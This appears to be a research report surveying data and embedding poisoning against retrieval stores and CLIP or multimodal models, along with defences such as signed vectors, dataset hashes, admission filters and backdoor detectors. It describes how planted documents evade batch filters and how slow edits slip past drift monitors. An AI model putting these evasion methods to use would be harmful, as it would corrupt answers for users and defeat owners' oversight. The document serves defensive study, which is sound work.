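An attacker could still replace the store with an older version that has a genuine signature. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study signed update packages that prevent this by numbering the versions and recording them in a public log. In this scheme, one key can add records, but replacing or deleting existing ones requires signatures from several editors.

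### What VectorPin signs

Wanger's scheme, VectorPin, attaches a small signed file called a pin to each embedding. The pin contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the vector's number format and length, the encoder's name and the time of signing. It can also include a hash of the encoder.

Two programs can represent the same content with different bytes, which would produce different hashes. For example, a computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. VectorPin converts the text to a standard form before hashing it and uses a fixed byte order for the vector's numbers.

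The verifier can report seven different failures.

| Failure | What the verifier found |
|---|---|
| Unknown key | It has no public key for this signer |
| Invalid signature | The signature doesn't fit the pin |
| Vector tampered | The stored vector differs from the signed one |
| Source mismatch | The text differs from the signed one |
| Model mismatch | The pin names an unexpected encoder |
| Shape mismatch | The vector has the wrong number of entries |
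| Unsupported version | The verifier can't read this version of the format |

In the helmet example, overwriting the vector would produce "vector tampered", while changing the description to "electric kettle" would produce "source mismatch". According to Wanger, an invalid signature may mean that an attacker is active, a changed vector should be quarantined until the owner rebuilds it from the source, and a changed text may only need a new pin.

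None of these checks runs the encoder, so VectorPin avoids the computation and rounding tolerance that the re-embedding check described earlier requires. A system could check signatures on every search and run the full comparison each night, which would also catch changes from direct edits to the storage files or from a restored backup.

The exact check has drawbacks. A database that returns only a compressed approximation of each vector would fail it on every record, unless the owner signed the compressed version. The source hash covers text, so the shop would need a separate hash for the helmet's photo. A corrupted encoder with the expected name would pass the model check, which compares only names. The basic pin doesn't identify its record, although the owner can add a record number to the signed part.

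### What vector databases offer

The survey in *VectorSmuggle* covers six vector databases (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma and pgvector) and FAISS, a search library. The five purpose-built databases all had access controls and encrypted connections. None of the seven had a built-in check on the integrity of stored vectors or could attest to where a vector came from. According to Wanger, this is because their developers designed them for search and recommendation, where the vectors were not confidential and tampering was not a major concern.

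The survey relies on vendors' documentation from around May 2026 and doesn't cover checks that customers build themselves. Wanger also has an interest in the result, because he works for ThirdKey, which publishes VectorPin. He writes that the open-source release is partly meant to make it easier for a database vendor to adopt or acquire the scheme. Readers don't have to trust him as much on the claim that VectorPin detects any later change to a vector, because it follows from the properties of the hash and they can check it against the published specification.

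### Images that anyone can replace

Signing is simplest when one organisation holds all the data, but large image datasets are usually just lists of links and captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many of the linked images an attacker could replace by buying expired domains, as described in the previous section. The table shows some of their results.

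| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and even on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for $1,000. The researchers also bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, which showed that people were still downloading CC3M, an older dataset, at least 29 times a month.

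In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and kept the original captions. A CLIP model trained on the altered dataset gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of trials.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash of each image. The user's software hashes every downloaded image and discards those that don't match. This stops the attack completely if the maintainer calculated the hashes before anyone replaced the images. LAION's hashes for one of its collections covered only the image addresses and captions, so they didn't protect the images themselves. PubFig and FaceScrub had image hashes, but most download programs didn't check them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added image hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them.

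### The cost of an exact match

Websites often change images for harmless reasons, such as resizing or compressing them. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with a 2023 download. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. By the figures in the table, an attacker could have gained control of roughly 2,600 images for $1,000.

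A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it summarises an image's appearance instead of its exact bytes. That tolerance also lets attackers design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. For LAION-400M, only the original CLIP embeddings survived, so they counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity between its current and original embeddings was below 0.99. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed by this measure, about 45% of the dataset. The researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. In CC3M, one domain had changed images and a new owner, but the owner was a domain speculator who served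 advertisements.

A less wasteful policy would use hashes to decide which images need further checks. In the CC3M comparison, 1.1 million images would pass immediately, and the defender could run caption checks or outlier detection on the remaining 1.8 million. This would keep most of the data, but the defender would again depend on statistics for every image that had changed.

### What official guidance recommends

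The NSA and its partner agencies adopted much of the case for provenance in their May 2025 guidance. They recommend hashing data in storage and in transit, and signing the original version of each dataset. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision, using quantum-resistant signature standards. The agencies also want owners to record changes in a signed, append-only database. If a dataset's certificate fails a check before a training run, they advise the owner to abort the run and audit the data.

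For web datasets, the agencies endorse the image hashes that Carlini and colleagues proposed. They also advise maintainers to re-download the images periodically and remove or review any that have changed. For photos and other media, they recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata that can record who made a file and how it was edited. They warn that credentials alone can't establish whether the content is true. Credentials on a genuine helmet photo also wouldn't prevent someone from pairing it with a caption about a kettle.

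The agencies advise using statistical checks as well as signatures. To find poisoned data, they recommend anomaly detection and filtering before training, though they describe the filtering of web-scale data as a "best-effort endeavor". They also say that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. This rule is weak evidence by itself, because a harmless pipeline change caused the sudden rise on the design platform described earlier, and a patient attacker can make changes slowly.

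OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists weaknesses in vectors and embeddings among the top risks for applications built on language models. It recommends regular audits of the knowledge base, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that it doesn't specify how to tie a stored vector to its text. They also cite the Open Source Security Foundation's June 2025 specification for signing AI models. Signing an encoder this way would help reveal a later substitution, but it wouldn't show whether the encoder already had a backdoor when its developer signed it.

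### Valid signatures on bad records

A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the record was sound at the time. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin accepts a malicious vector if the attacker controls the signing process or has stolen the key. It also accepts a correctly computed embedding of a document that someone had already falsified. He suggests adding signed records of the earlier stages, from fetching the document to computing the embedding, but this still requires trusting whoever supplied the document.

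Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a case in which a signer attached misleading vectors to texts that had passed review. In the planted-note test described earlier, the note reached the model for all 100 questions when nothing checked the vectors against the text. A signature check would not have caught the misleading vectors, because their signatures were valid. The researchers work for a company that sells software in this area, but their argument doesn't depend on the size of the effect, since signing a vector doesn't require comparing it with its text.

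They also tested 19 updates to signed packages. Checks on signatures, hashes, version numbers and editors' permissions rejected all 12 updates that broke the structural rules. Both mistakes came from the part of the system that assessed content, which quarantined a harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one on a subject the package didn't already cover. The experiment supports both sides of the argument, since the cryptographic checks enforced the rules about who could change what but could not assess the content of an addition that followed those rules.

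A genuine copy can preserve false information. Carlini and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's official snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Editors may soon reverse the change, but the snapshot keeps it, and a hash of the snapshot would confirm that the false text was authentic. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, ignoring limits on editing and bans. They propose delaying the release and including corrections from trusted editors. They estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors reverse from 50% to 90%. This protection comes from human review, and a signature would only preserve the result of that review.

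*MutMem* (2026) describes an agent memory that checks signatures, hashes and version history before it returns a stored item, and returns nothing if verification fails. In *MutMem-V2* (2026), the system can also mark an item as poisoned and sign that classification, which is reversible. The paper does not present the classification as a ruling on whether the item is true.

### New and unsigned material

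Many useful stores have to accept material that no trusted party has signed. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested what happens when a system refuses such material. The experiment used LightRAG, a retrieval system that searches passages and also builds a graph of the facts in them, to answer questions about British building regulations. Without a defence, planting five false passages per question made the system give the attacker's value, such as a wrong stair width, for 33 of 150 questions.

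The most effective defence was a filter that removed passages from any document whose hash wasn't on an approved list. In a test on 72 attacked questions, each asked three times, the system answered every time. Of the 216 answers, 85.7% were correct and only 5 gave the attacker's value. Adding two more layers of defence reduced the attacker's successes to zero, but mainly because the system then refused to answer about 80% of the questions.

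The filter didn't judge content, so it couldn't distinguish a false document from a genuine new amendment that nobody had yet approved. When it excluded a real amendment, the system still answered 17 of 20 relevant questions correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list, because LightRAG had already copied the amendment's wording into descriptions in its graph. These descriptions carried no record of their source, so the filter missed them, and the remaining false answers came through the same route. Blocking that route would make the filter safer, but could also keep genuine amendments out until someone approved them. The thesis covers only one system and one set of regulations, but the same problem could affect any store that keeps summaries or other derived data without recording their sources.

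*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) proposes that every entry in such a graph carry a signed link to the event that created or changed it, and that the system warn an AI agent about entries without one. The paper notes that current implementations of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to data, don't provide this information.

General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted original to sign. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different sites, and the NSA guidance repeats this advice. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude legitimate pairs that appear only once.

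Requiring every contributor to sign their uploads wouldn't stop a malicious contributor with a valid key, because their poisoned records would be accepted like any others. But once another check or a user's complaint had exposed one bad record, the owner could use its signature to find everything signed with the same key, remove it from searches and stop accepting new records from that contributor.

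## The case for watching what happens when the data are used

Poisoned documents that have valid signatures and look ordinary beside their neighbours do no harm until a search retrieves them, and a backdoor stays inactive until someone supplies its trigger. Some researchers argue that defenders should monitor searches, answers and incoming images because poisoned and clean data may differ visibly only when a system uses them.

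### A filter for new documents

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested how much an owner can learn about a document before anyone has searched for it. They studied an admission filter, which accepts or rejects each document on arrival, that they had proposed in earlier work. It is meant to keep out hubs. The owner keeps a list of n sample queries, called sentinels, and records the similarity τᵢ that a document must exceed to enter the top k results for each sentinel qᵢ. The filter then calculates the hub rate of a new document with embedding d:

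h(d) = (number of sentinels for which cos(d, qᵢ) > τᵢ) / n.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentinels and the filter rejects any document with a hub rate of 2% or more. A page that appears in the results for 150 sentinels has a rate of 15%, so the filter rejects it. A page about the recall of one rare helmet might appear in the results for only two sentinels, a rate of 0.2%, so the filter would accept it.

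An attacker who wants to influence the answer to a single question doesn't need a hub. Only sentinels near that question would retrieve a document written to match it, and an unusual question may have few sentinels nearby. Pathak and Sharma tested this on 100,000 documents, mostly about science, health and finance, with 5,570 sentinels and a threshold that rejected 1% of honest documents. For 50.6% of 10,200 queries, a single document placed at the query could pass the filter. Ten documents took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places.

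To test whether this changed answers, the researchers planted ten ordinary-looking documents for each target question, each giving a meaningless code as the correct answer. The documents passed the filter and took all ten places. The language model that wrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the code for 88% of the targets and never did so without the planted documents. The code made successes easy to count, but a plausible false claim might succeed more or less often.

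### Why the attack looks like a specialist upload

The filter examines documents one at a time, so Pathak and Sharma added two tests that compare documents arriving together. One measures how similar the documents are to each other, and the other how often the same sentinels would retrieve several of them. An attacker who knew about these tests could make the documents less alike while keeping them close to the target question. With all three checks in place, planted documents still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places. Loosening the false alarm limit to as much as 10% of honest uploads did not reduce this number, which fell to zero only when the checks flagged every honest batch whose documents shared a topic.

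An honest upload on a specialist subject can look much like planted data. Suppose a manufacturer uploads ten documents about a newly announced helmet recall. Their embeddings are close together because they share a subject, and few sentinels are nearby because nobody has asked about the recall yet. Ten planted documents aimed at one unusual question form a similar pattern. The two batches differ in whether their claims are true and whether users want the information, but the positions of the embeddings don't show either.

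Pathak and Sharma's Proposition 1 expresses this as a limit on any detector that uses only the embeddings of a batch and the sentinels. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of honest batches on one topic, with the same number of documents in each batch. Then

recall − FPR ≤ TV(A, B).

The total variation distance (TV) between A and B is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of possible batches. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

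The proof follows from this definition. A detector divides all possible batches into those it flags and those it passes. Its recall is the probability of the flagged set under A, and its FPR is the probability of the same set under B, so the difference between them can't exceed TV. Adding randomness to the detector doesn't help, because that only averages over several such divisions. If TV were 0.05, for example, a detector with an FPR of 1% could catch at most 6% of attacks. The attacker can choose the kind of batch that makes TV smallest.

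### How strong the limit is

The proposition doesn't show that TV is small, so Pathak and Sharma tested how well a detector could separate honest batches from attacks. They trained a classifier on thousands of examples, using the similarities within each batch, its overall shape and its position relative to the sentinels. When the honest batches were in their natural positions, the classifier separated them from attacks perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even for niche subjects with few sentinels nearby.

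The researchers then moved batches of real documents to positions like those the attack uses. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.46 against these batches, slightly worse than guessing. At an FPR of 1% on a stream of honest uploads that included the moved batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

The 4.2% figure therefore depends on how often honest uploads land in these positions. Pathak and Sharma argue that a legitimate specialist would produce such batches, but the classifier easily distinguished the natural niche batches they tested from attacks. A store that mostly receives documents on familiar subjects might catch far more than 4.2% of attacks. However, documents from existing collections may be a poor substitute for material on a subject entirely new to a store, which seems most likely to be confused with an attack.

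The classifier's failure also doesn't rule out a better one. Any detector's recall minus its false positive rate gives a lower bound on total variation distance, but Pathak and Sharma treat their best classifier's result as if it were close to an upper bound. Their other experiments do show that the weakness isn't confined to one dataset or encoder. On a collection of general web pages, planted documents kept 7.8 of the ten places despite all three checks. In separate tests with five encoders, they kept between 7.6 and 9.3.

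Pathak and Sharma claim in their abstract that the attack defeats "every ingestion-time filter", but their proposition doesn't cover filters that check who supplied a document, such as the list of approved documents in He's experiment on building regulations. They acknowledge this exception, though they note that document stores open to the public often can't verify their contributors.

The proposition also doesn't cover filters that read the text. The researchers tried one that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It flagged none of the fluent planted documents, because their wording was slightly more predictable than that of genuine ones. A filter that checks whether claims are true might still work. It could compare each claim with trusted sources, or detect when ten new documents contain the same unsupported claim. It would have more difficulty with specialist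 material that no trusted source covers.

### Looking at which queries retrieve new documents

Pathak and Sharma propose a second detector that runs after searches begin. For each query, it measures the share of top results that arrived recently and counts the different queries that retrieve the same group of new documents. They expect a legitimate upload on a new topic to attract questions from many users, and planted documents to appear almost exclusively for their target. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, this detector caught every attack at a false positive rate of 1%. It also did not flag 714 ordinary queries that had retrieved new legitimate documents.

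The increase from 4.2% to 100% probably overstates the benefit of knowing which queries retrieve the documents, because the 4.2% came from a harder comparison that included honest documents moved to places with few sentinels. In the second test, ordinary queries retrieved the honest uploads, so the uploads must have been near real questions. The earlier classifier might also have done well on them.

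Rare queries are a problem because an honest new document on an obscure subject may, like a planted one, appear in the results for only one query. In a legal archive where users seldom ask similar questions, the detector could flag much of the legitimate new material. Even the published test, with 714 queries for 300 uploads, averaged only about 2.4 queries per upload if each query retrieved documents from one upload, so the difference between an attack and a small honest upload may be narrow.

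Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that an attacker could also submit queries to make planted documents look popular. An owner could count only queries from established users, but the detector would then depend on verifying identities, much like the provenance checks it is meant to supplement. The detector is also weaker if the attacker targets questions that many people already ask, spreads the documents across several such questions, or adds them slowly enough that they no longer count as recent.

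### Harm before detection

A detector that relies on searches may let some users receive bad results before it has enough evidence. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, calculated a minimum for a related system, an admission filter that adds sentinels as users begin asking about new subjects and rechecks documents it has already accepted. It rejects a hub once at least τ sentinels retrieve it. Suppose c₀ existing sentinels already do so, each new sentinel raises the count by at most r, and the system needs m queries to notice the new subject. If the subject has few other documents, the number of queries that retrieve the hub before the filter can reject it is at least

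m + ⌈(τ − c₀) / r⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and c₀ is below τ. With the values from one of Pathak's experiments, m = 5 and τ = 14, and with c₀ = 0 and r = 1, the minimum is 5 + 14 = 19. That matches the median he measured.

Faster software can't reduce this number, because each new sentinel comes from a real query that has already retrieved the hub. The formula doesn't apply directly to the detector in Pathak and Sharma's paper, which looks for documents that few queries retrieve. But that detector also needs searches before it can measure demand. On a subject that users ask about once a month, collecting 19 queries would take more than a year and a half.

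### Answering from separate passages

A retrieval system can also limit the damage without identifying the poisoned documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which generates separate answers from different passages and combines those answers. In an ordinary system, the language model reads all the passages together, so one malicious passage can affect how it treats the rest. In RobustRAG, a malicious passage can affect only the answer generated from it alone or from the small group of passages that includes it.

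A simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a word within one answer doesn't increase its count. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest, without showing it the passages again.

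This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Suppose a search returns nine honest passages and one malicious one, and the system answers from each separately, then keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers. If "Everest" appears in seven honest answers, the attacker can't remove it. If "Fuji" appears in none, the attacker can raise its count only to one, so the system drops it. If "Nepal" appears in two, it stays only if the answer from the malicious passage also includes it. The defender can run the final step both with and without "Nepal". If both answers are correct, no single malicious passage can make the system answer that question wrongly.

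RobustRAG also has a version for longer answers, such as biographies, where keywords lose too much information. At each step, the model predicts the next word separately from each group of passages, and the system adds up each word's probabilities across the groups. No probability can exceed 1, which limits each malicious group's influence. If the highest total isn't far enough above the second highest, the system can use the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

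Xiang and colleagues mainly tested searches that returned ten passages, one of them malicious. On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of questions, while the ordinary system could guarantee none. It also reduced the success rate of two known kinds of attack from more than 90% to about 10%. RobustRAG requires more computation because the model must respond to each of the ten passages separately before producing a final answer.

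RobustRAG works only if useful, harmless passages outnumber malicious ones. Harmless passages that don't help answer the question don't count, so if four of ten retrieved passages are malicious and only three are useful, the malicious ones could outweigh the useful ones. Putting more passages in each group can improve ordinary answers because the model has more information for each answer, but it also lets one malicious passage affect more of the evidence. If all ten passages are in one group, RobustRAG becomes an ordinary retrieval system.

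Pathak and Sharma's attack violates this condition by taking all ten places. The separate answers would then agree on the false claim and make it look well supported. Combining RobustRAG with admission checks might help, since the checks cut the planted documents to an average of 4.5 places on the main collection. Genuine passages would then hold a small majority, but perhaps only some of them would be useful. On the general web pages, where planted documents kept 7.8 places, genuine passages would usually be in the minority. Counting answers by independent source instead of by passage could make it harder for one attacker to fill the results, but it would require reliable provenance.

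### Detecting triggered images in CLIP

Monitoring can also reveal a backdoor in an encoder. Here the suspicious item is an image that someone submits to the trained model, whether or not that image is in the store. This helps against the truthful-caption attack described earlier, which may leave no mismatch in the training data. Once the model has learned the trigger, the attacker can put it on an unrelated image, and the model's prediction will then conflict with what the image shows.

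Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, introduced an early method for detecting such images in CLIP. Their method compares an image with two kinds of text for every class the model can choose. GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions of the class, covering features such as shape and colour. It also writes an unrelated sentence, which the method adds to a simple caption naming the class. For "goldfish", the unrelated sentence might describe a city street. The score for an image with embedding v is

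Ω(v) = Σⱼ [cos(v, dⱼ) − cos(v, rⱼ)],

where dⱼ is the average embedding of the descriptions of class j and rⱼ is the embedding of the caption with the unrelated sentence. Clean images respond more strongly to the difference between these texts. The researchers suggest that this is because a trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that doesn't match detailed descriptions well. The detector therefore flags images with low scores.

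The table shows the average AUROC for three target classes on ImageNet. TeCo is an earlier detector that damages each image in various ways and checks how consistently the model classifies the damaged versions.

| Attack | BDetCLIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.968 | 0.860 |
| Faint overlaid image | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Small patch, truthful captions | 0.967 | 0.864 |
| Faint overlaid image, truthful captions | 0.975 | 0.944 |

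BDetCLIP performed about as well against backdoors planted with truthful captions as against the others. It processed 50,000 images in just over three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours. But its results depended on the wording of the texts. Raising the limit on the unrelated text from ten words to 30 lowered the AUROC for one overlay attack from 0.887 to 0.644.

The method was much less effective against BadCLIP, an attack designed specifically for CLIP, where its AUROC was only 0.694. Fine-tuning the poisoned model with CleanCLIP again failed to remove the backdoor, but it raised the detector's AUROC to 0.909. Niu and colleagues left the study of attackers who know about the detector to future work.

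Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, found that a clean image of a cat matches both "a photo of a cat" and its paraphrases, while an image that a trigger has moved towards that caption matches it closely but stays far from the paraphrases. Their detector collects paraphrases of the caption the model predicts and uses the paraphrases' embeddings to define a small region of the embedding space. It then flags images that lie too far from the part of this region that best separates clean images from triggered ones.

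Song and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed existing detectors against leading attacks and worked on several datasets. Their finding may seem to contradict Niu and colleagues' result that triggered images are less sensitive to changes in text, but both would make sense if the trigger links an image to particular wording without giving it the other visual features the wording describes. An attacker might weaken the signal in Song and colleagues' test by poisoning the training set with more varied captions.

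*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) notes that researchers usually test a CLIP backdoor on a small task chosen for the attack. This leaves it unclear whether the backdoor still works when someone uses the same model to search or rank images. Good detection during classification therefore doesn't show how well a monitor would protect an image store.

### Changing the question about an image

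Multimodal language models answer questions about images, so a defender can test whether the answer still depends on the question. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace the question with random tokens and run the model again on the same image. Their detector, Trap on Text, first looks for a phrase that appears in both answers. If a backdoor makes a model refuse every question about a triggered image, the model may give the same refusal in response to the random tokens.

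Some clean images could also produce similar answers, so the detector then compares the model's confidence. For each token in an answer, it calculates the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to possible token i. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many seem about equally likely. A nonsense question usually makes a clean model less certain, while a triggered model stays confident. The detector flags an image if the answers share a long enough phrase and their average entropies differ by less than a set threshold.

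Rong and colleagues tested two models, LLaVA and InternVL, after fine-tuning them on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. Trap on Text reduced this to between 0% and 0.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean examples. When the attacker trained LLaVA to give differently worded refusals, up to 4.54% of attacks still succeeded. The maximum was similar, at 4.46%, when the attacker combined a visual trigger with an extra word in the question, although this attack was weaker to begin with.

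These attacks suit the detector because they produce the same refusal to every question. A backdoor that gives a different false answer to each question might not produce a repeated phrase. The detector also has to run the model twice for each question, which roughly doubles the computation needed to answer.

### Keeping the necessary records

Pathak and Sharma's proposed search detector needs a log of recent queries and the arrival time of every document. It runs in the background and doesn't slow uploads, whereas their batch tests add about 10% to the time it takes to insert a document. But a query log can reveal a patient's illness or a company's legal problems. Deleting the log quickly protects users, though it leaves the owner with less evidence of demand for rare subjects and makes slow attacks harder to reconstruct.

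A training set has no comparable search log, and the model already contains the backdoor by the time a triggered image reaches it. Blocking the image prevents that misuse without repairing the model. It may also give an investigator the first clear view of the trigger. The investigator could then search the training data for other images with the same mark and find out who supplied them.

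## Can hostile change be told from ordinary change?

In the earlier example, comparing a store with its baseline found 1,010 changed records, of which 1,000 had ordinary changes and ten had hostile ones. More precise measurement won't separate the two groups unless they leave different traces. A defender can recognise some ordinary changes by their traces and rule them out, but others alter a store in much the same way as an attacker would.

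### Ordinary causes and their traces

| Cause | Trace in the embeddings | Can the owner exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder version | Every vector moves, including those of the probe set | Yes, by freezing the encoder |
| New chunking | Passages and their vectors change, but the source documents don't | Yes, by repeating the chunking from the sources |
| Lower numerical precision | Every vector moves, though its text is the same | Yes, by recomputing at the original precision |
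| New topics | New vectors appear in regions that were nearly empty | No |
| Changed word use | New texts and queries land near different neighbours | No |

Causes that can be ruled out can still move vectors a long way. One is a change in chunking, which means splitting a long document into passages and embedding each one. Suppose a shop merges two passages, "red cycling helmet" with the vector (3, 4) and "tax return form" with the vector (−4, 3). If the encoder simply averages the vectors, the merged passage gets (−0.5, 3.5), which is 45° from each original, a cosine distance of 0.29, even though the wording is unchanged. Lower precision can have a similar effect. The 8-bit encoder described earlier turned vectors by a median of about 17°. A hostile edit, such as deleting "not" from a safety instruction, might turn a vector much less.

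The owner can account for these causes with a frozen encoder and a complete log of writes. If the encoder and its settings stay the same, any movement larger than rounding error means someone has changed the text or the vector. The owner can also rerun each logged job on its recorded inputs and cross off every change the rerun reproduces. If automated jobs made 900 of the 1,000 honest changes, this shrinks the list from 1,010 records to 110 and raises the hostile share from one in 101 to one in 11.

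An encoder upgrade moves every vector at once, which could hide an attacker's edit. The owner can hash all the source texts before the upgrade, check the hashes afterwards, and compute the new embeddings only from texts that match. The owner then doesn't have to judge whether a particular vector moved too far.

New topics are harder to deal with because most stores exist partly to take them in. Changes in word use can also cause honest texts to be misplaced. If cyclists start using an old word as a nickname for a recalled helmet, a frozen encoder will still give the word its old meaning and may place texts about the recall among unrelated records. Freezing the encoder removes one source of drift but makes the encoder less suited to new material, so the owner will eventually have to upgrade.

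For these changes, the log shows which account wrote a record and when, but not whether the content is true. Pathak and Sharma had the same problem with batches of specialist documents, which could occupy the same positions in embedding space as documents from an attack.

### Drift that responds to the defender

Attackers may still behave differently from ordinary users over time. Research on this mostly concerns concept drift, a change in the data that a trained model receives. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, argue that hostile drift depends on the classifier the defender has deployed. An attacker submits test inputs, learns what the classifier accepts, and shapes the malicious data to match. Ordinary drift, such as a change in customers' tastes, would happen whichever classifier was deployed.

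They used this dependence to build a detector called Predict-Detect. It divides the data's features into two groups and trains a classifier on each. Only the first classifier answers users, so an attacker can learn how to fool it but gets no feedback about the second. When an attack begins, the two should disagree more often. The detector tracks a running average of disagreement,

Dₜ = λDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)dₜ,

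where dₜ is 1 if the classifiers disagree about item t and 0 if they agree. With λ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last few thousand items. If it moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, the detector asks a person to label a batch. It confirms the drift if the first classifier's accuracy has also fallen significantly, and then retrains both classifiers.

The table shows average accuracy on data streams with five successive simulated attacks. The CAPTCHA dataset contains mouse movements by people and bots. MD3 is an earlier detector that counts the items the classifier labels with low confidence.

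| Method | Share of items labelled | CAPTCHA | Phishing pages | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 54.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| MD3 | 0–2% | 54.9% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Predict-Detect | 5% | 96.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Checking every label | 100% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 95.0% |

MD3 missed most of the attacks because the simulated attackers discarded inputs that seemed likely to fall near the classifier's boundary. Predict-Detect was nearly as accurate as checking every label.

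However, Sethi and Kantardzic kept the legitimate data the same throughout each stream, so their experiment shows only that the detector can find hostile change when nothing else is changing. Telling hostile change from ordinary change is harder. Checking the labels wouldn't necessarily separate the two, since ordinary drift can also make a classifier less accurate.

The classifiers' disagreements are still useful for choosing which items people should inspect. In a synthetic stream where 10% of items were malicious, reviewers had time to label a tenth of the items collected after an alarm. The share of malicious items among those labelled was 10% when the researchers chose them at random, and 43% when they took up to half from the items on which the classifiers disagreed. The owner of a document store could try something similar by keeping a second encoder private and looking for records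 whose neighbours differ sharply between the two encoders. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test this, and it would probably miss a false document whose meaning places it near the target question under any good encoder.

### Single false records and false subjects

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested streams that contained both ordinary and hostile change. They distinguish instance-based attacks, which insert separate corrupted examples, from concept-based attacks, which insert a coherent group of examples that looks like a new subject. Separate corrupted examples can slow or distort a model's adaptation to a real change. A coherent group can trigger a false drift alarm and make the model adapt to the inserted examples.

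In the helmet shop, a few unrelated false descriptions would be an instance-based attack, and fifty consistent reviews praising an invented safety standard would be a concept-based one. Outlier detectors may miss the reviews because each has the other 49 as close neighbours.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, training reduces the influence of extreme examples, and a gate can switch off inputs that look like noise. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common as a stream continues, while attacks remain a small and perhaps periodic part of the stream.

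The experiments used 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million examples. The instance-based attacks randomly gave 5% to 25% of the examples a wrong label. The concept-based attacks inserted between 10 and 100 artificial groups of 250 examples. A classifier that relied on the new detector showed no sharp loss of accuracy even with 25% of the labels corrupted. With the five earlier detectors tested, accuracy often fell close to random guessing, and the artificial groups did more damage than the wrong labels.

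The paper's summary score is less reliable than its accuracy results. The formula measures the share of performance lost, so lower scores should be better, but in the tables higher scores count as better. With equal weights on five attack levels, the formula also can't give a score above 0.2, yet the published scores go up to 0.95.

Korycki and Krawczyk measured the classifier's accuracy, which doesn't show how often their detector flagged ordinary changes as hostile. Their attacks were also random, not designed around the detector's assumption that hostile data stays rare. A genuine new subject is rare at first, so it could look like an attack, and a patient attacker could keep adding records until a false subject looked like real drift. The detector also needs class labels, which document stores rarely have.

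### Five degrees at a time

The NSA's rule of thumb that attacks tend to be abrupt fails when the attacker works slowly. Suppose an attacker edits a record repeatedly, and each edit turns its embedding by 5° in the same direction. The cosine distance between successive versions is 1 − cos 5°, or 0.0038. A monitor that compares each version with the previous one and raises an alarm at 0.01 will miss every edit. After 18 edits the vector has turned by 90°, the same angle as between "red cycling helmet" and "tax return form" in the two-number example.

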